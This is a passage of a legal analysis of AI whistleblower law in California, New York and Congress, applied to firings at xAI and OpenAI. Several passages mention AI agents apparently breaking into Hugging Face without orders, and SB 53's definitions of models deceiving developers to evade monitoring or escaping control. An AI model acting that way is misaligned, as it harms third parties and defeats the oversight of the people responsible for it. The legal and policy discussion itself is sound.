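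### OpenAI's product policy executive

Ryan Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice president of product policy, and her team wrote the rules and safeguards for how people use the company's products. According to TechSpot, she spoke out against an "adult mode" for ChatGPT that Altman had announced in October 2025. OpenAI fired her in January 2026 after a leave of absence, and says it did so for sex discrimination against a male colleague.

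Beiermeister told The Wall Street Journal that the allegation was "absolutely false", according to Futurism. OpenAI denied any link between her departure and the concerns she had raised there, but it does not seem to deny that she objected to adult mode. It is unclear whether she discriminated against the colleague, and whether OpenAI would have fired her over his accusation if she had supported the launch.

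### Applying sections 1102.5 and 1102.6

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5, covers Kim, who worked in Palo Alto, and would cover the former OpenAI employees if they worked in the state. It protects employees who report information that they have reasonable cause to believe discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. In *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, the California employment law firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik DeBlouw suggests that reports of a threat to public health or safety also qualify, but the text of the section is narrower.

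Kim's lawyers therefore connect his warnings to particular laws, some more convincingly than others:

- **Weapons.** They cite a federal law against giving out information on making explosives or weapons of mass destruction. The part they cite requires knowing that the recipient intends to use the information for a violent crime, and a company usually doesn't know that about a chatbot's users.
- **Discrimination.** They cite a section of California's Government Code which declares that no one "should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI. This reads more like a statement of policy than a rule a company can break, so it may do more for Kim's public policy claim than for his retaliation claims.
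- **Consumer protection.** Kim believed that xAI was misrepresenting Grok to customers as safe and unbiased. This is probably the easiest fit, because ordinary consumer law already forbids false claims about a product.

Kim has to prove only that he had reasonable cause to believe xAI had broken one of these laws, not that it had. His lawyers also allege that Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid testing that European rules required. That allegation would not help Kim under section 1102.5, which does not cover violations of foreign law.

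The three OpenAI researchers have a weaker claim under section 1102.5, because their letter doesn't accuse the company of breaking any law. Making a model harder to monitor is dangerous but may well be legal, unless it breaches a duty under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. The break-in at Hugging Face would better support a claim, because breaking into computers is a crime and Korbak and Balesni helped investigate how it happened. It is far from clear that a company commits that crime when its agents act without orders, but an employee could reasonably suspect it. Section 1102.5 also protects disclosures that are part of an employee's job, so OpenAI could not defeat such a claim by arguing that the two were only doing their jobs.

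Beiermeister's objections might qualify if she warned, for example, that adult mode would expose children to sexual material in violation of the law, but they would not if she only thought it was bad for users or for the company.

Section 1102.5 also requires the employee to have made the disclosure to a government agency, to a person with authority over the employee, or to another employee who can investigate or correct the violation. Ba, Musk and xAI's head of legal should all count. It doesn't matter if Ba already knew about Grok's problems, because the California Supreme Court held in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023) that a report can be protected even when the recipient already has the information.

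Korbak's messages to METR probably don't qualify, because METR is not a government agency or an OpenAI employee. The October 8 letter doesn't help either, since the three wrote it after OpenAI had fired them. They would have to rely on what they told managers, executives or board members before they were fired.

Section 1102.6 sets the rules of proof, which are a version of the contributing-factor test. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court held that the employee does not have to prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. Balesni has called his dismissal "pretextual", but he could win in court even if OpenAI really was angry about how he handled information, as long as a protected report also played a part in the dismissal.

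The timing helps Kim, since Ba fired him three days after he briefed Musk and about a month after his written report. His claim under section 98.6 may also help, because since 2024 that section has created a rebuttable presumption of retaliation when an employer acts within 90 days of protected activity. But xAI kept Kim on during nine months of complaints and let him move to the safety team, so it could argue that a company bent on punishing him would have acted sooner. Kim could answer that the danger to Ba grew once Musk was listening.

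If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the burden shifts to the company to show legitimate, independent reasons for it. "Not working out" would be a weak defense unless xAI has records that explain it. OpenAI says it investigated before firing the three researchers, so it presumably has records. In Beiermeister's case, a well-supported finding of sex discrimination would be a legitimate reason unrelated to adult mode.

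Section 1102.5 also does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets. OpenAI has not publicly relied on this exception, but it would be an obvious defense if the material that Korbak or Balesni shared included technical details of unreleased models.

### When an employee talks to an authorized evaluator

Korbak says that "talking to METR was my job". That is a good answer to the charge of leaking, but it does not make what he told METR a protected disclosure. The same would be true of a hypothetical engineer whose company assigned her to help an outside evaluator reconstruct a break-in by the company's AI agents.

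If she sends the evaluator the logs it asked for, she is doing her job and has leaked nothing. But section 1102.5 does not protect her, because the evaluator is not on its list of recipients. If she works at will, the company could regret its openness and fire her for sending what it had told her to send. She might have a claim under her contract or on public policy grounds, but probably not as a whistleblower.

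Now suppose she concludes from the logs that the company failed to report the break-in as the law required, and she tells both her manager and the evaluator. Her report to her manager is protected, but her message to the evaluator probably isn't, so the company may say it fired her only for the message. It would then have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her even if she had never spoken to her manager, which could be difficult if she told them both the same thing on the same day.

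If she instead sends the evaluator design details of an unreleased model that have nothing to do with the break-in, the company can fairly call it a leak. The trade-secret exception would probably apply, and the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets would not help her because it covers only confidential reports to officials and lawyers.

Section 1102.5 also forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee because it believes she has disclosed a violation to a government agency or may do so. A company that fires her because it expects her to go to a regulator is breaking the law, even if she has so far spoken only to the evaluator. The section does not clearly cover a company that fires her because it fears the evaluator will tell the regulator.

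The engineer's protection therefore depends largely on who the evaluator is. If she reported the same violation to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, section 1102.5 would probably protect her because the center is a government agency. Private evaluators such as METR do similar work, but employees who talk to them do not get the same protection.

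Whether Korbak's messages were part of his job or leaks depends on what OpenAI had agreed to show METR, what his managers told him, and which policies were in force when he sent each message. Fewer disclosures to evaluators may count as leaks in the future, because Altman publicly committed on September 12 to giving independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access".

### Evidence of retaliation and of lawful dismissal

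An employee can break a rule and also suffer retaliation. The case then depends on what the company would have done about the broken rule if the employee had never raised a concern. The best evidence is usually how the company treated others who broke the same rule and what managers wrote before the dispute began.

| Former employee | Evidence of retaliation | Evidence of a lawful dismissal |
|---|---|---|
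| Korbak and Balesni | Managers approved the messages, or colleagues sent similar ones without punishment. Executives complained in writing about their warnings. | The messages clearly broke written rules that both men had seen. OpenAI has fired others for similar breaches. |
| Wang | IT records confirm that she asked to lose the access. She told the executive at once, and OpenAI has forgiven similar mistakes. | Access logs show that she opened sensitive messages repeatedly or on purpose. |
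| Kim | Ba wrote about stopping the presentation, or gave colleagues conflicting reasons for the dismissal. | Written criticism of Kim's work, or a decision to end his project, predates his warnings. |
| Beiermeister | OpenAI took up the accusation only after she opposed adult mode, or punished similar conduct less severely. | Witnesses or messages support the colleague's account, and the people who decided to fire her had no stake in the launch. |

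The companies hold most of this evidence. By suing, Kim gained the power to demand documents from xAI and question Ba under oath, unless the case ends early. Press reports from October mention no lawsuit by the OpenAI researchers. Balesni has invited OpenAI to put any specific concerns in writing, but expects it will not.

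## California's SB 53 and New York's labor law

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, protects some AI staff who report a serious danger even if their employer has broken no law, which the state's general whistleblower statute does not do. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. In the last weeks of the legislative session, its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, accepted much narrower whistleblower terms than the bill had contained in July. New York has no special law for AI whistleblowers, but its general labor law covers more people than SB 53 and sets no minimum number of deaths that a reported danger must threaten.

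### Who counts as a covered employee

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists only two publicly known frontier developers as of January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was large. xAI has probably become large since SpaceX acquired it in February, because SpaceX's revenue now counts too. Other companies have probably passed the computing threshold as they train bigger models.

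SB 53 does not protect staff at a company below that threshold, however dangerous its models are. Above the threshold, the whistleblower sections apply to all of a company's general-purpose models, including the smaller ones.

Only a "covered employee" can use SB 53's own protections. This is an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." The law defines four kinds of incident:

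- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or alters or copies them, and this causes death, injury or property damage;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, leads to actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is hurt;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

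It isn't clear how many people this includes. The Institute for Law & AI notes that anyone working on information security arguably addresses the risk of stolen weights, so a broad reading could include much of a company's staff. A narrow reading might cover only the safety team, or only its members who handle catastrophic risks. The institute expects that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are covered, but thinks a court may have to decide. An engineer on a product team who comes across an alarming test result by accident is probably not covered, but she couldn't be sure before reporting it.

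The definition excludes contractors, although AI companies rely on them heavily for safety testing. In its September analysis of the bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says that outside red-teamers and auditors get no protection. The institute thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that she is an employee.

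### Reports of catastrophic danger

A covered employee can report a danger if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities create a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" arising from a catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and that a model will have contributed materially to the harm. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

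The law excludes risks from information already public in much the same form, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share prices does not count toward the $1 billion.

These conditions settle some of the cases that the general statute leaves open. If tests show that a model can give expert-level help to someone making a bioweapon and the company releases it anyway, a covered employee can now report that. If the model helps a human hacker attack a power grid, the employee probably can't report it as a catastrophic risk, because a person is directing the attack. The Institute for Law & AI notes that this holds however large the attack is. It also criticizes the single-incident rule, because a model might contribute to hundreds of deaths at different times and places without any one incident passing the threshold.

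The wording also leaves a gap for purely financial harm. A risk of $1 billion in property damage is catastrophic by definition, but the employee must also show a danger to public health or safety. A model that might steal billions from bank accounts without hurting anyone could pose a catastrophic risk without meeting that second requirement.

An employee also has to estimate the size of a disaster that has not happened, which the institute worries will discourage people from reporting. The institute calls the threshold unprecedented and notes that a risk of 49 deaths does not seem to be bad enough to report under the text.

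Under SB 53, a covered employee may report a *danger*, which can exist before anyone is hurt. The San Francisco Public Press wrote in a December 2025 investigation that the law mostly protects people only after harm has occurred, because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual injury or damage. But the list of incidents only helps define who is a covered employee. When the Public Press asked Wiener whether the law protects warnings made before the harm, he answered, "I think it would be before or after", and the text supports him. Employees also need only reasonable cause to believe that a risk would cause a given amount of damage. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the Public Press that they would have to prove it, which overstates the requirement, though reasonable cause may still be hard to show with a threshold this high.

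### Reports of broken transparency rules

A covered employee can also report that the developer has violated SB 53. This may be the more useful protection, because the law created several new duties. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. It must publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

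SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to release a model without following its own safety policy, if that policy is part of its published framework. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of law, and SB 53 explicitly includes violations of its own provisions. A product engineer who is not a covered employee under SB 53 is therefore still protected if she reports that her company broke its framework or misled the public about a catastrophic risk, but SB 53 does not protect her if she reports a danger that breaks no law.

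Her protection therefore depends partly on how the company writes its framework. She has something definite to report if the company skips a specific test it promised to run before release, but much less if it promised only to "consider appropriate evaluations." Because companies write these frameworks themselves, the law may give them a reason to promise less.

### Where reports can go

SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The employee does not have to report to the company first. She can also use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline.

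The Institute for Law & AI reads "federal authority" broadly but doubts that it includes members of Congress. It also finds it odd that employees cannot take a pure warning of catastrophic risk to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports. Reporters and private evaluators such as METR are not on the law's list of permitted recipients either. The law has no exception for going public in an emergency, so it lacks the last-resort protection that the "right to warn" signatories asked for in 2024.

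Frontier developers may not make or enforce any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making these reports. They also may not sign a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report the general statute protects. These bans would protect a covered employee who went to the attorney general from a non-disparagement clause like OpenAI's, but not one who criticized the company in a newspaper. The law does not specify whether people remain covered employees after they leave, which is when companies usually ask for such promises.

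Developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either with a notice at work or in writing once a year. Developers that use the yearly notice must decide which employees receive it, so the notices might be useful evidence of whom a company considers covered.

### The anonymous channel

Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a reasonable way to report inside the company anonymously. The law sets a timetable:

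1. An employee who believes in good faith that there is a catastrophic danger, or a violation of SB 53, submits a report.
2. Every month, the company tells the person who made the report how its investigation is going and what it has done in response.
3. At least once a quarter, the company shares the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. It leaves out any officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

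The Institute for Law & AI considers the quarterly updates the most important feature, because the board learns from them what worries the staff and can check that the channel works. Directors who receive the updates can't easily claim later that they weren't told.

The law leaves the design of the channel to the company and doesn't say who should run it. The institute warns that employees may hesitate to use one run by the company's lawyers or by an executive they might want to report. The law also doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify who wrote an anonymous report, which may not be hard if only a small safety team can use the channel.

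SB 53 also allows an employee to submit a report through the channel in good faith, but its ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause. If the company identifies and fires her, and a court finds that she was sincere but unreasonable, she has no claim under SB 53 even though she used the channel correctly.

### Proof, remedies and yearly summaries

SB 53 uses the contributing-factor test, as California's general statute does. An employee can also ask a court for a temporary order while her case continues. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and it must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. An early order to reinstate an employee could help her more than damages years later if her visa depends on her job or her equity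 is about to vest.

The law is less clear about what a whistleblower can win. It allows attorney's fees and says that its remedies add to those in other state laws, but it does not list lost pay, damages or equity. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for lacking compensatory and punitive damages and a proper filing deadline, and predicts litigation over what relief is available. The Institute for Law & AI is less worried because it thinks the Labor Code's existing remedies apply, but it objects to the size of the state's fines. The labor commissioner can impose at most $10,000 for retaliation, while a large developer that breaks SB 53's transparency rules faces up to $1 million per violation. A $10,000 fine would be negligible for a company with $500 million in revenue, though a lawsuit by the employee could cost it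 much more.

The attorney general's response to a warning is also uncertain. The institute notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The attorney general may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The state's Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight more staff and about $2 million a year under the bill, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the September 2 version. That version gave the department more to do than the final law does.

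Starting January 1, 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly summary that combines and anonymizes the employee reports the office has reviewed. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or an employee's confidentiality. The reports themselves are exempt from California's public records law.

### From SB 1047 to the September amendments

Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024, and Newsom vetoed it that September. It would have required safety protocols, audits and the ability to shut a model down. The San Francisco Public Press says its whistleblower terms covered employees, contractors, advisers and board members who reported any risk of serious harm. The Assembly committee describes them more narrowly, mentioning employees who report noncompliance to the labor commissioner or the attorney general.

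SB 53 began in 2025 as a smaller bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for an April hearing, lists no opposition. Wiener added the transparency rules in July, after an expert panel convened by Newsom published its report, and industry groups objected. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reproduces the July text with the committee's own amendments. The table compares the March draft, the July text and the enacted law.

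| Clause | March 2025 | July 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers | Developers that spent at least $100 million on computing power to train a model | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in revenue | All developers above 10²⁶ operations |
| Protected people | Employees | All employees and officers, plus contractors, unpaid advisers and board members who work on catastrophic risk | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
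| Outside evaluators | No provision | A ban on contracts that stop them from reporting to the authorities | No provision |
| Size of the danger | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The July numbers, in a single incident that also endangers public health or safety |
| Cyberattacks | Any cyberattack | Attacks that a model carries out or assists | Attacks with no meaningful human oversight |
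| Reports of violations | False or misleading statements about managing the risk | Any violation of the transparency rules | Any violation of the transparency rules, which are now weaker |
| Anonymous channel | All covered developers | All covered developers | Only developers with over $500 million in revenue |

Some of the changes helped staff. In July, the committee lowered the threshold from 100 people to 50. By then the bill also banned contracts that silence employees, while the March draft had mentioned only rules, regulations and policies. The final law's ban on retaliation has no minimum revenue, so it protects covered employees even at a frontier developer that earns very little.

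The largest cuts came at the start of September. The analysis of the September 2 version still describes protections for "employees and contractors", but the September 5 version covers only some employees. The July bill covered every employee but used the phrase "assessing, managing, or addressing catastrophic risk" to limit which contractors and advisers it protected. The September 5 version uses a very similar phrase to limit which employees it protects.

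The final law also dropped the July text's clause on evaluators. That clause would have barred developers from using contracts, such as confidentiality agreements, to stop an organization like METR from warning the attorney general about a catastrophic risk. It would not have barred a developer from retaliating by ending the evaluator's access.

### Who asked for a narrower law

The advocacy groups Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. In the spring they argued that AI staff are likely to be the first to know about a danger, and that because the industry is almost unregulated, the danger may well not involve breaking any law. They wanted to extend the existing protections for reporting lawbreaking to cover reports of such dangers.

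The California Chamber of Commerce, the trade group TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it. In their July letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces, they warned that people could abuse the whistleblower sections and harm companies' trade secrets, intellectual property and reputations. They worried that even a law limited to people who work on critical risks could cover everyone who tests a model. They also objected to calling contractors employees, which could confuse their status elsewhere. They proposed the term "covered person" instead, which would have included both employees and contractors, so the final law went further on contractors than the letter had asked.

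After the September amendments, the same groups said they would still oppose the bill unless Wiener changed it further. They complained that it rewrote whistleblower law for a single industry and that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective for research, where people disagree about what is risky.

The Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group, opposed the bill outright. It said the definition of catastrophic risk was vague and left room for "subjective interpretation by whistleblowers or regulators". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group also opposed the bill.

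Anthropic was not among the bill's registered supporters in July but was in September. In its September letter, the company praised the "clear whistleblower protections" and did not mention contractors. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance". These facts show that Anthropic endorsed a bill containing the narrower terms, but not that it asked for them.

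OpenAI is not on the committee's lists of supporters and opponents in either month. At the September hearing, the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked why the large platforms had not taken positions, and Wiener replied that he couldn't speak for them, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The Public Press cites a Rolling Stone report that "the company" worked to weaken SB 53, but the passage discusses both OpenAI's president and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and it is unclear which company is meant.

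The record does not show who obtained the change to "covered employee" or the removal of contractors. The Assembly committee's September analysis attributes the amendments in general to "opposition concerns". Adam Billen of Encode testified that the last round of amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders. His colleague Sunny Gandhi told the Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm protected insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. Wiener's staff acknowledged talks with TechNet.

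When the Public Press tried to find out more, Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters organizations had sent to other committees, but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff, citing an exemption that allows it to withhold them.

### The case for a law that could pass

Gandhi defends the result as a compromise. He argues that protecting too many people would greatly increase the number who might use the protection unfairly against their employers, and that companies have a real interest in keeping their trade secrets. For the sponsors, a narrow law was also better than another veto. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, reported that analysts thought Newsom was more likely to accept SB 53 because it replaced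 detailed engineering requirements with disclosure. The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

It is a reasonable argument for the bill as a whole, but there is less evidence that the whistleblower sections had to shrink. The long extract from Newsom's veto message that the committee quotes criticizes SB 1047 for focusing on large models and ignoring how people use them, and doesn't mention whistleblowers. Newsom's own panel then suggested protecting a broader range of reports than the law did at the time. The governor's staff may have said something different in private, but no public document shows that he would have vetoed a bill that covered contractors.

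Some early supporters were disappointed. The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, told the San Francisco Public Press that it was concerned about the narrower definition. Rosenberg said that if this was the only AI safety law California ever passed, it was "nowhere near good enough". The Public Press also compared SB 53 with federal protections for workers in aviation, car manufacturing and railroads, and found that those laws cover contractors and a wider range of hazards.

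The Institute for Law & AI takes a more favorable view, saying that SB 53 "greatly improves" AI safety law in California but only partly succeeds on whistleblowing. It credits the law above all with increasing the number of safety problems staff can report. This seems fair. Almost all of that increase comes from the transparency rules, which every employee can help enforce. The protection for warnings about dangers that break no law is new and important in principle, but it covers few people and dangers.

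### Use of the law since January 2026

There are no official figures yet on how many people have used SB 53. The attorney general's first yearly summary is not due until January 2027, and the reports are confidential. The summary may reveal little, because the Assembly committee expected it not to show which developer each report concerned. It also won't count reports that employees make only inside their companies.

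Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI does not test the law, because xAI fired him more than three months before it took effect. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired around October 1, 2026 might have a claim. Their work on monitoring, investigating an incident and building safety cases probably made them covered employees. They would need to show that they had warned a manager or another permitted recipient of a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. Their statements to METR would not count.

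### New York's section 740

New York's general whistleblower statute, section 740 of its Labor Law, protects an employee who reports an activity that she reasonably believes breaks a law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It applies to every industry and covers former employees and individual independent contractors, so a freelance red-teamer in New York may have protection that she would lack in California. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a significant danger to even one person can qualify. The employee does not have to judge whether a disaster would kill more than 50 people or whether a human would be directing the model.

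Section 740 protects reports to a supervisor or a public body, including legislatures, courts and government agencies. Unlike SB 53, it requires an employee to make a good-faith effort to notify a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem before she goes to a public body. There are exceptions, for instance if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that her supervisor already knows and will not act. An employee who misjudges an exception could lose her protection.

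A worker who wins under section 740 can get her job back or pay in place of it, plus lost wages, legal fees and sometimes punitive damages. California's law makes it easier for workers to prove their case, because it has a contributing-factor test that section 740 lacks. Section 740 also doesn't require an anonymous channel or regular updates to the board.

An engineer in New York who finds that a model helps human hackers attack hospitals could report this as a danger under section 740. A colleague in San Francisco with the same job and test results would need to find a violation of law to report, because SB 53 doesn't count human-directed attacks as catastrophic risks. Many AI companies are headquartered in California, so California's weaker rule on dangers probably applies to more of their staff.

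### How the RAISE Act lost its employee protections

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act might have added protections specific to AI. In July 2025, while the bill awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's decision, California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared it with SB 53. The committee wrote that the RAISE Act protected both employees and contractors, with a $10,000 penalty for each violation of those provisions. It cited an amended print of the New York bill, which may have differed from the text that the legislature passed.

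Hochul later proposed replacing the whole bill with language taken almost word for word from SB 53, according to a City & State report cited by the San Francisco Public Press. OpenAI and Leading the Future, a political group that OpenAI's president helped fund, had lobbied her to align the two laws. The bill's sponsors, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, resisted and kept some stronger provisions on accountability and liability. Hochul signed the act in December 2025. New York will rely on its existing labor law to protect employees who report dangers, according to the Public Press.

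Neither the committee nor the Public Press explains when the separate employee protections were removed or who wanted them removed. Staff may have lost little. Section 740 already covered contractors and dangers that involve no violation of law, so copying SB 53's definition of a covered employee would have added nothing on either point. But staff did miss the chance to get SB 53's anonymous reporting channel and its easier standard of proof.

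In September 2026 New York's attorney general asked AI workers to report their concerns to the state. The request makes it easier for workers to know where to go, but it does not change section 740. If a worker reports to the state without first telling her supervisor, section 740 still protects her only when one of its exceptions applies.

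## The bills before the United States Congress

Since 2025, members of Congress have proposed federal protections for AI whistleblowers in a short stand-alone bill, in an amendment to the annual defense bill, and in a long package that would also override some state AI laws. None had become law by early December 2026.

The short bill is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it on May 15, 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, led the matching House bill, H.R. 3460, according to MeriTalk. Chris Coons of Delaware, one of the Democratic sponsors, said in a statement that he had long worried that tech companies know much more about the risks of their products than regulators, independent researchers and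 the public do (Office of Senator Coons, 2025).

### Which warnings the Grassley bill would protect

The bill would protect reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A vulnerability is any security lapse that could let a person, including a foreign entity, steal or otherwise acquire AI technology that is at or beyond the state of the art. The worker doesn't have to show that a theft has happened or that one would cause harm. The definition fits a badly guarded copy of a model's weights better than a model that breaks out of its test environment, because it is about a person acquiring the technology.

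An AI violation can be either of these:

- a violation of federal law, including regulations, related to the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The second kind would give private-sector AI staff across the country protection for warning about a danger that breaks no law. Most of them now lack this protection. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths, as SB 53 does, and no threshold for computing power or revenue. It would cover workers in any job, so a product engineer who came across an alarming test result would qualify. The definition of AI is broad enough that the bill would also cover staff at a bank or hospital that uses AI.

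The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report to the attorney general, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. They could also report to a supervisor, or to a colleague they reasonably believe can investigate or address the problem. They would not have to tell the company first, though workers in New York usually must. The bill would protect a worker who was wrong if her belief was reasonable. Reporters and private evaluators such as METR are not on the list of recipients.

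The bill protects a "lawful act" of providing information, but the word "lawful" could cause trouble because the bill doesn't amend the Defend Trade Secrets Act, whose immunity covers only reports of suspected violations of law. If an employee gives an agency confidential test results about a danger that breaks no law, her company could argue that she violated trade-secret law and therefore did not act lawfully. A court might well reject that argument, since it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but Congress could settle the question by adding one sentence.

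### From a complaint to a court

A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, which would follow a procedure that Congress wrote for aviation workers and that uses the contributing-factor test. If the department made no final decision within 180 days, and the worker had not caused the delay in bad faith, the worker could sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

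*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, written for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, July 2026), lists a time limit of six years from the retaliation or three years from learning the key facts, whichever is later, up to a maximum of ten years. This limit applies to lawsuits, but a worker can't sue without first complaining to the department. The aviation procedure allows 90 days for that complaint, and the Grassley bill sets no other deadline. Someone who found evidence of retaliation a year after her dismissal might already be too late.

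The burden of proof raises a similar problem. The bill applies the aviation procedure's burdens of proof to complaints at the Department of Labor but doesn't repeat them for lawsuits, whereas the Sarbanes-Oxley Act expressly applies them to both. Because the bill forbids retaliation "because of" a report, a company could argue that a worker who reached court had to meet the harder but-for test. This looks like a drafting oversight that would be easy to fix.

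A worker who won would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. The department or court could also order "any other appropriate remedy".

No contract could waive these rights or force a worker into arbitration before she sought relief. For reports that the bill protects, this would override parts of OpenAI's old exit agreement, such as the release of retaliation claims. The bill would not have protected Daniel Kokotajlo, because he stood to lose his equity for refusing to sign the agreement, and the bill covers retaliation only for making a report or helping with an investigation.

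### The gaps its supporters want to close

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want Congress to strengthen it before passing it. They object first to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which they say no federal whistleblower law has used before. They argue that a worker would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly. The company could then defend itself by pointing to almost any response, however cosmetic.

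They overstate the burden somewhat, since a worker would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. The phrase may do more harm to the first person who notices a danger. Suppose a tester finds that a model can help someone make a pathogen, tells her manager, and is fired the same day. The company has had no time to respond, so it could argue that it had not yet failed to respond adequately. She could reply that firing her was itself an inadequate response, but a law meant to encourage early warnings shouldn't make her argue about it. Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase and protect any report of a substantial and specific danger.

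Gitau and colleagues also want to protect outside evaluators. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, so it would stop an evaluation organization from punishing its own staff, but not an AI developer from cutting off the access those staff need. Their proposal would cover anyone to whom a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. It would still leave out independent researchers who probe public systems without an invitation. Sayidali and colleagues point out that these researchers risk account suspensions or lawsuits.

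It is also unclear whether "back pay" includes equity. A California appeals court held in *Shah v. Skillz* that stock options are not wages, though the bill's wording on remedies is broad enough that a federal court could still award lost equity. The median pay for an Anthropic engineer is $557,000, of which $240,000 to $312,000 is not equity. For a year out of work, an engineer on that pay would receive double back pay of about $480,000 to $624,000 if equity didn't count, and about $1.1 million if it did. Gitau and colleagues propose naming equity in the bill's text.

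Contracts can also keep people from reporting at all. The Institute for Law & AI warns that companies can use broad nondisclosure agreements to neutralize a whistleblower law unless the law makes those agreements unenforceable. The Grassley bill makes them unenforceable for protected reports, but Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office that broad agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they are. Sayidali and colleagues want to ban companies from imposing such terms at all, with a provision modeled on the SEC rule that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of breaking. The SEC brought a record number of cases under that rule in the 2024 fiscal year, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty.

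Gitau and colleagues make several other proposals:

- **State law.** Workers could report violations of state AI laws as well as federal ones, and report them to state officials.
- **Refusing and helping.** A company could not punish someone for refusing an order she reasonably believes is illegal, or for helping a colleague make a report.
- **Timing.** Courts would presume that a punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation, unless the company showed otherwise. California already has this rule.
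- **Visas.** A company that withdrew its sponsorship of a foreign worker's visa because of a report would be retaliating. The worker could get permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her case continued.
- **Temporary orders.** A worker could keep her job while the case went on.
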